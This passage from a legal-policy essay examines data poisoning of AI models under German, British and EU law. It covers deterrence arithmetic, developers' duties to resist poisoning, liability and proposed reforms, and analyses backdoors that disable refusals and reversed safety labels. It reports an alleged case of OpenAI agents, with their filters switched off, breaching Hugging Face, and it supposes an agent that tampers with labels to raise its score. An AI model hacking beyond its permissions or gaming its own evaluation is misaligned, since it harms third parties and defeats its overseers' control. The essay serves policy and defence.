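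If she has opted out, a commercial developer that copies the picture for training will probably infringe her copyright. But her copyright doesn't give her permission to interfere with the company's computers, so the opt-out would not settle whether she acted "without right". It could still support a defence under national law and, like a robots.txt file, would be useful evidence of her intent.

Article 3 of the same directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific research even if the artist has opted out. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied the German version of this rule to LAION, a non-profit that makes lists of images, which companies have used to train image generators. An appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. So if the illustrator's picture harmed a researcher's model, she could not use her opt-out as an argument against the researcher.

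Commercial developers have less freedom in Britain, where the mining exception covers only non-commercial research. A company normally needs a licence to copy the illustrator's work there for commercial training, even if she hasn't opted out. But the Computer Misuse Act contains no exception for acts against infringers.

### Whose data does a German poisoner alter?

Section 303a of Germany's Criminal Code sets a prison term of up to two years for unlawfully deleting, suppressing or altering data, or making it unusable. The text, reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 303a StGB*, doesn't say that the data must belong to someone else. Without such a limit, people could break the law by editing their own photos. German courts therefore ask who has the right to control the data. In 2013 the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg held that this right normally belongs to the person who directly caused the data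 to be stored.

Applied to the illustrator's picture, that rule gives three answers:

| Data | Who controls it | Does anyone alter it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The file on the illustrator's computer and website | The illustrator | Yes, she does, which is lawful |
| The copy in the company's dataset | The company, because its crawler stored it | No, it was already altered when it arrived |
| The model's parameters | The company | Yes, when the company trains the model |

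The model's parameters are the only data changed by the poison that could count as someone else's. The company runs the training, but German law also punishes a person who commits an offence through someone else, even an unwitting victim. A prosecutor could argue that the poisoner used the company to damage its own model. The defence would say that the company wanted training to change the parameters and got a worse result than it expected. As under the CFAA, the prosecutor's argument is stronger if the poison enters during fine-tuning.

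### Entering data with intent to harm

The computer sabotage offence in section 303b does not depend on whose data is changed. The version in Hochschule Mittweida's *§ 303b Computersabotage* covers a person who enters or transmits data "with the intention of causing detriment to another" if this significantly disrupts data processing that is important to someone else. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five if the processing is important to another person's business. In especially serious cases, such as those with very large financial losses, it is ten years.

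The federal government proposed this offence in a 2006 bill, *Entwurf eines … Strafrechtsänderungsgesetzes zur Bekämpfung der Computerkriminalität*. It explained that entering and transmitting data are neutral in themselves but can cause serious disruption when people misuse them, for example by flooding a server with requests. The intent requirement separates such misuse from ordinary network activity. Detriment includes any harm, financial or not, but the person must know that the act will necessarily cause it.

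That requirement should protect most artists. An illustrator who posts one altered picture can't know that any company will train on it, let alone that it will harm the model. Poison Fountain's published aim would again help a prosecutor, although even its organisers can't be certain of succeeding. The person planting a backdoor intends to remove a safety feature the company wants, which is a detriment even if the company loses no money.

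Transmission raises the same doubt as under the CFAA, and again it would be easiest to prove against the website owner.

The need to show disruption is a further obstacle. According to the German government, the act must impair the smooth running of data processing more than insignificantly, and a model with a backdoor runs as smoothly as before. However, the government also said the offence protects operators' and users' interest in data processing functioning properly. A chatbot that gives out weapons instructions isn't functioning properly, so a court could reasonably find disruption, particularly if the company had to withdraw the model. An attempt is also a crime under both sections.

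An illustrator who needed a defence could invoke section 32 of the German Criminal Code, which allows necessary defence against a present, unlawful attack. The harm doesn't normally have to be proportionate to the interest being defended, so this is potentially more generous than American self-help. Without an opt-out from data mining, however, the copying is probably lawful and there is no unlawful attack to resist. Even with an opt-out, the defence would be doubtful, because the poison takes effect long after the copying, blocking the crawler would often be a milder solution, and the defence doesn't cover harm to innocent users.

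For most of these offences, German prosecutors also need a complaint from the victim, unless they find a special public interest in the case. Some AI companies may prefer not to file a complaint.

A 2024 draft law would have protected researchers who look for a security flaw in order to report it, as long as their actions were necessary to find it. *Anlage 2 Synopse* (2024), which compares the draft with the existing law, shows that this exception would have applied to section 303a. The version of section 303a on Lexmea in April 2026 doesn't include the exception.

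### Likely outcomes

The predictions below assume that the prosecutor can prove who carried out each act and why. The words in brackets show how much confidence each prediction deserves. Confidence is low wherever the prediction depends on a reading of the statute that no court has tested.

| Act | Britain | EU minimum rules | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An artist's altered picture | Probably no offence (medium) | No penalty required (high) | Probably no offence (medium) |
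| Corrupted pages sent to a crawler | Probably an offence under section 3, even if no model suffers (low) | Probably an attempt at most (low) | Probably attempted sabotage at most (low) |
| A backdoor that switches off refusals | Probably an offence under section 3, and under section 3ZA if the risk is serious enough (low) | Data interference if the poster counts as altering the parameters, otherwise perhaps an attempt (low) | Possibly data alteration or sabotage, with a stronger case if the poison enters during fine-tuning (low) |

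## Deterrents and liability rules for alignment data

A law against planting backdoors deters only people who think a court might punish them. This is a particular problem for alignment data, which is used to train or test a model's safety behaviour and includes preference comparisons and safety evaluations. A fault in this data may stay hidden until nobody can trace it to the culprit.

### When a penalty deters

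The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh what they could gain from a crime against the punishment they can expect. On that view, the law deters a data poisoner if:

chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of a successful case × sanction > the poisoner's gain

Attribution means identifying the person responsible. Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding. The sanction covers everything the poisoner would lose, including money, liberty and future work.

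Suppose a criminal offers an employee of a chatbot's developer, a paid annotator and an anonymous web poster $20,000 each to weaken the chatbot's refusals. Each would consider the punishment as bad as losing $500,000. The chances below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Employee | Annotator | Anonymous poster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Attribution | 80% | 75% | 5% |
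| Successful case | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| All three | 20% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Expected penalty | $100,000 | $60,000 | $500 |

On these figures, only the poster should accept. Employees leave login records and a labelling company usually knows whom it pays, so investigators start with a short list of suspects, whereas the poster could be almost anyone on the internet. A prosecutor who found the poster would still have to persuade a court that leaving a document for a crawler counts as transmitting it.

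Severity alone would deter the poster only if the sanction exceeded $20 million, 40 times as much. Raising the chance of attribution from 5% to 50% would increase the expected penalty only to $5,000. Harsher sentences would probably deter even less than the formula predicts, because criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment is a stronger deterrent than its severity.

If all three of the employee's chances were halved, the expected penalty would fall to $12,500 and the bribe would be worth taking. Deterring insiders therefore depends on the developer keeping good logs and checking its data.

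Some poisoners won't make this calculation. Someone who regards refusals as censorship may care far more about removing them than about $20,000, and a foreign agent whose government refuses to extradite them has little to fear from an American court. To stop people the law can't deter, the developer has to keep poisoned data out or find it before release.

### Duties to resist and report poisoning

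Developers have more control over detection and attribution than anyone else, so a law that makes them look for poison could deter more people than a longer prison sentence would. Four sets of rules come closest to doing this:

| Rule | Who must comply | Duty relevant to poisoning | Incident reports | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, article 15(5) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Take measures against data poisoning where appropriate | Covered by a separate article | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
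| EU AI Act, article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Reduce systemic risks and secure the model | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish how they protect unreleased model weights (large companies only) | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

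Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act is the only provision that names data poisoning. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on training data. That sentence doesn't limit who the attacker might be, so the better reading is that a provider must consider employees and annotators as well as outsiders. The paragraph's opening sentence, however, mentions only "unauthorised third parties", which could be read as excluding a company's own staff.

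Article 15 of the EU AI Act won't apply for some time. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028. A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so article 15 may never apply to the data used to train it to refuse dangerous requests.

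Article 55 is therefore more important for alignment data. It requires providers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. It also requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Those risks could well include sabotage of its safety training, even though an annotator who reverses labels doesn't breach cybersecurity in the usual sense. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in both articles.

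The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The maximum fine for breaching them is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

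California's law focuses on a model's weights, or parameters. A large developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by outsiders or its own staff. Someone who poisons the training data changes the weights only indirectly, through the developer's own training run.

The reporting rule is narrow as well. Unauthorised modification of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a backdoor before release would usually have nothing to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state didn't require a report even when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

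This is a serious gap for purchased data, because a saboteur caught at one labelling company can sign up with another. Confidential reports to a regulator, even of incidents that hurt nobody, would let the regulator warn other developers that had used the same people. Aviation authorities already collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

### Who compensates an injured person

Suppose a user gives a poisoned chatbot the secret signal, the chatbot explains how to make a toxic gas, and the gas injures the user's neighbour. The neighbour can sue the user and the poisoner, but if the user has no money and the poisoner is unknown, only the developer is left to seek compensation from.

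In an American negligence case, the neighbour would have to prove that the developer didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The rule against claims for purely financial loss doesn't apply, because the neighbour was physically hurt. Reasonable care would depend on what the developer knew and what precautions were practical. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that breaches by AI agents become easier to call foreseeable as they become more common, and the same should be true of poisoning.

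The developer would argue that two criminals, not its own carelessness, caused the injury. Two California Supreme Court decisions about stolen vehicles show how judges approach this argument. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the court held that a driver who had left her key in a parked car wasn't liable to a man injured by the thief's driving. But in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964), it upheld a judgment against the people responsible for a two-ton truck left unlocked overnight with the key inside. The truck was in a rough area, where theft was more likely, and an inexperienced driver could do a lot of damage with it.

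A developer that made ordinary checks and missed a clever saboteur is more like the car driver. A developer that had been warned that someone was sabotaging safety labels, and still bought them from people it hadn't screened, is more like the people who left the truck.

A developer sued over harm from a poisoned chatbot has a weaker excuse in the user's crime than in the poisoner's. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, defendants can't escape liability by blaming a crime if their conduct was careless because that crime was likely. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for toxic gas because some users may be criminals.

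A developer that loses in court may not owe all the damages. In California, each defendant can owe all of the victim's economic loss but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If the neighbour has $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings and $2 million in pain and suffering, a developer that is 20% at fault could owe $1.4 million. The neighbour would have to seek the other $1.6 million from the poisoner and the user, and would probably never collect it.

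### The EU's new product liability rules

An injured person would have an easier case in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and a link between the two, but does not have to prove carelessness.

Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability. A European developer, unlike a Californian one, therefore couldn't ask a court to deduct the poisoner's share.

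The developer could argue that the defect was impossible to find. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed it, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. In Lamerton and Roger's work on secret loyalties, audits of the finished model mostly failed, which would help the developer. But a check of the training data succeeded, so a developer that never checked its data would struggle to show that nobody could have found the defect.

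It could also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), under the previous directive, the EU's highest court held that printing bad health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the advice and left grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's answer is also information, but the neighbour would complain that the software had lost a safety function, which seems the stronger argument.

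The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and only individuals can claim under it, so a business that deployed faulty code from a poisoned model would have to rely on its contract. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence that it has, the court must presume that the product was defective. But a company that never kept records of its training data has none to disclose, so a separate duty to keep them would make this rule more useful.

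### When a company's own AI agent tampers with data

Like a human saboteur, an AI agent can tamper with data while carrying out a task. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for its rogue AI systems.

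According to the complaint, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real targets. About 700 agents took part in the attack. They allegedly used leaked credentials, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports the alleged malicious uploads. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

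The dataset was a way to break into a server, not to poison a model. This helps one of LASST's claims, that OpenAI introduced a "computer contaminant" under § 502 of California's Penal Code. The term covers harmful computer instructions, so it fits a dataset that makes a server run an attacker's code much better than it fits a batch of reversed safety labels.

LASST relies on California Civil Code § 1714.46, often called AB 316, which has been in force since January. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still raise other defences, such as that its conduct didn't lead to the injury or that others share the blame, as the Independent Tribune explains.

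The claimant still has to prove that a person acted knowingly, as section 502 requires, and a computer program's knowledge isn't obviously its owner's. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's answer that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The best evidence for this may be the timing. The complaint says that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and that the attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July. That suggests OpenAI knew its agents could misbehave, but it doesn't show that anyone knew they would enter another company's computers, so proving knowledge looks like the weakest part of the case.

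LASST also has to show that it was itself harmed. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, but its chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue. LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and says it was harmed because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and the public about the breach. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), although time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. LASST wants a court order, not compensation, so even a victory wouldn't settle who has to pay for the damage.

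If an agent trying to improve its test score changed the safety labels in a public dataset, another developer that trained on them would have the same difficulty proving knowledge in a claim under § 502. A negligence claim would probably fail because the loss is purely financial. AB 316 wouldn't help the developer, because it only removes a defence.

If an AI agent corrupts its own developer's alignment data, the developer is both the victim and the company responsible for the agent, so it has nobody to sue. A person later injured by the model could sue the developer, and AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the agent. That seems right, because the developer can limit which files the agent can change, while a threat of punishment won't deter an agent that hasn't been trained to care about it.

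### A new offence of degrading a model's safety

Legislators could make it an offence to place data where an AI developer is likely to collect it, with intent to weaken a model's safety behaviour. This would remove the doubts about transmission and damage. An exemption for people who alter their own works could protect artists who use Nightshade.

Basing that exemption on ownership would be a mistake, because someone who writes 300 documents to plant a backdoor also owns the copyright in them. It would be better to define the offence by its purpose. An artist who makes a model draw cows instead of cars then wouldn't need an exemption, because the artist isn't trying to make the model explain nerve agents.

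The harder objection is that a new offence does little about anonymity. Even if it raised the chance of a successful case against the poster from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty would rise only from $500 to $2,500, far below the $20,000 bribe. The offence would also punish people for publishing text, so an American court would examine it closely under the First Amendment. A narrow offence would still be worth having for the few posters investigators identify, but other measures should come first.

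### Amending the CFAA

In *Zero-Day Delivery*, a 2024 student article about military logistics, Mohr proposes widening the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's definition of "damage" to include any impairment to a system's output. Mohr thinks the statute already covers most poisoners who enter a computer to insert bad data, but probably not those who leave it on the open web, because the developer chooses to download it and accepts some risk in doing so.

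That change would mainly cover evasion, where someone tricks a model without altering it. Mohr concedes that it wouldn't cover open-web poisoning, which is the largest gap for alignment, and that it might cover fairly innocent behaviour. For example, a person who gets a chatbot to give a silly answer has arguably impaired its output. Congress would give prosecutors power over ordinary users without making it much easier to prosecute people who plant backdoors.

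A better amendment would state that damage includes a lasting change to a trained model that makes it less safe or less useful to its owner. This wording would settle the argument over whether a model trained on poisoned data from the start was ever sound. Congress could go further and treat planting data for a crawler to collect as a transmission, but Mohr warns that this could create "overwhelming liability", given how much people upload. Requiring proof that the person intended the damage would reduce that risk but not remove it, since even a weak charge can be expensive to defend against.

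Mohr prefers that the armed forces and their contractors not train on open data at all. A chatbot developer couldn't avoid open data in pretraining, which needs trillions of tokens, but it could buy its preference comparisons and safety tests from known people because those datasets are small enough.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Researchers who test whether a system accepts poisoned data make developers more likely to detect it. The Justice Department's policy protects good-faith security researchers from federal CFAA charges, but not from lawsuits by companies or from state prosecutors. A statute could protect researchers from all three if they used harmless, recognisable samples, told the developer promptly and didn't try to weaken a live model's safety behaviour.

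A saboteur could pretend to be a researcher, and the documents alone might not reveal the difference. A rule could require researchers to file a dated description of the experiment with a university or regulator before they begin. Saboteurs would be reluctant to give their names in advance, and the filing would give honest researchers evidence of good intent.

Registration wouldn't prevent accidents, because other people may copy a registered sample and the researcher can't remove it from a model that has already learned it. The safe harbour should therefore cover harmless markers in public data but require the developer's consent for anything that affects a model's refusals. With those limits, it is among the cheapest of these reforms and probably worth adopting first.

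### Provenance statements with penalties

Contracts can already require a supplier to state who labelled the data and how it checked their work. A statute could make such statements compulsory for alignment data and punish a supplier who knowingly signs a false one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a precedent in American company law. It requires chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison.

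The rule would work mainly by improving attribution. If reliable records raised the chance of identifying the annotator in the example from 75% to 95%, the expected penalty would rise from $60,000 to $76,000. The records would also help a developer prove which examples it trained on and help an injured person prove a defect.

However, a manager can honestly sign a statement without knowing that an annotator's work has made it false. A penalty for knowingly false statements wouldn't apply to that manager, and a penalty for innocent mistakes would drive small suppliers out of the market. The statute could require a few specific checks, such as reviewing a sample of every annotator's work, and punish suppliers who falsely claim to have done them. It should also let suppliers keep annotators' real names confidential unless a court asks for them, because people who label violent or political material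 may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Nobody could provide such a statement for the whole web. But this is the most promising proposal for purchased alignment data, because few people are involved and somebody already pays them.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer would pay for injuries caused by a poisoned model even if it had been careful. The main argument for this rule is that it requires injured people and courts to know less about the developer's precautions. Suppose a yearly data check costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million injury from 2% to 0.5%. The check prevents an average loss of $1.5 million a year, so a careful developer should pay for it. Under negligence, the injured person has to discover that the developer skipped the check and persuade a court that it was worth doing. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the injury whether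 or not it ran the check, so it has a reason to find the best checks itself.

The developer would object that it is being made to pay for a crime it did everything reasonable to prevent. This is unfair and could have bad effects. A company facing unlimited liability might avoid looking for backdoors in a released model, since finding one could give claimants evidence against it. A small developer might go bankrupt, leaving the victim with nothing. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall every copy.

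A limited version would be easier to defend. It could cover physical injury but not financial loss, which is roughly what the EU has chosen. Legislators could also cap liability for developers that kept full training records and promptly disclosed the fault, so that looking for backdoors would reduce rather than increase their costs.

### Insurance

Insurance could pay victims when the poisoner can't, and could cover the retraining costs that standard data contracts leave with the buyer. In the example of the reversed labels, a liability cap equal to the price of the order left $2.5 million of the developer's losses uncovered. If an order has a 1% chance of causing that loss, the insurer would need to charge $25,000, or 5% of the $500,000 price, plus its expenses and profit. Insurers could also charge less to developers that check every annotator's work, as they do for buildings with sprinklers.

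But the 1% is a guess, because nobody has good figures for how often poisoning happens. Many developers may also suffer losses at the same time. An insurer covering 20 developers on those terms would expect to pay $500,000, but it could owe $50 million at once if all 20 had bought data from the same saboteur.

Some insurers, uncertain about AI, have excluded it from their coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general business liability policies. Making insurance compulsory now might therefore leave policies very expensive or unavailable. It makes more sense to require near-miss reports and reliable provenance records first, which would give insurers some of the figures they need, and consider compulsory insurance later.
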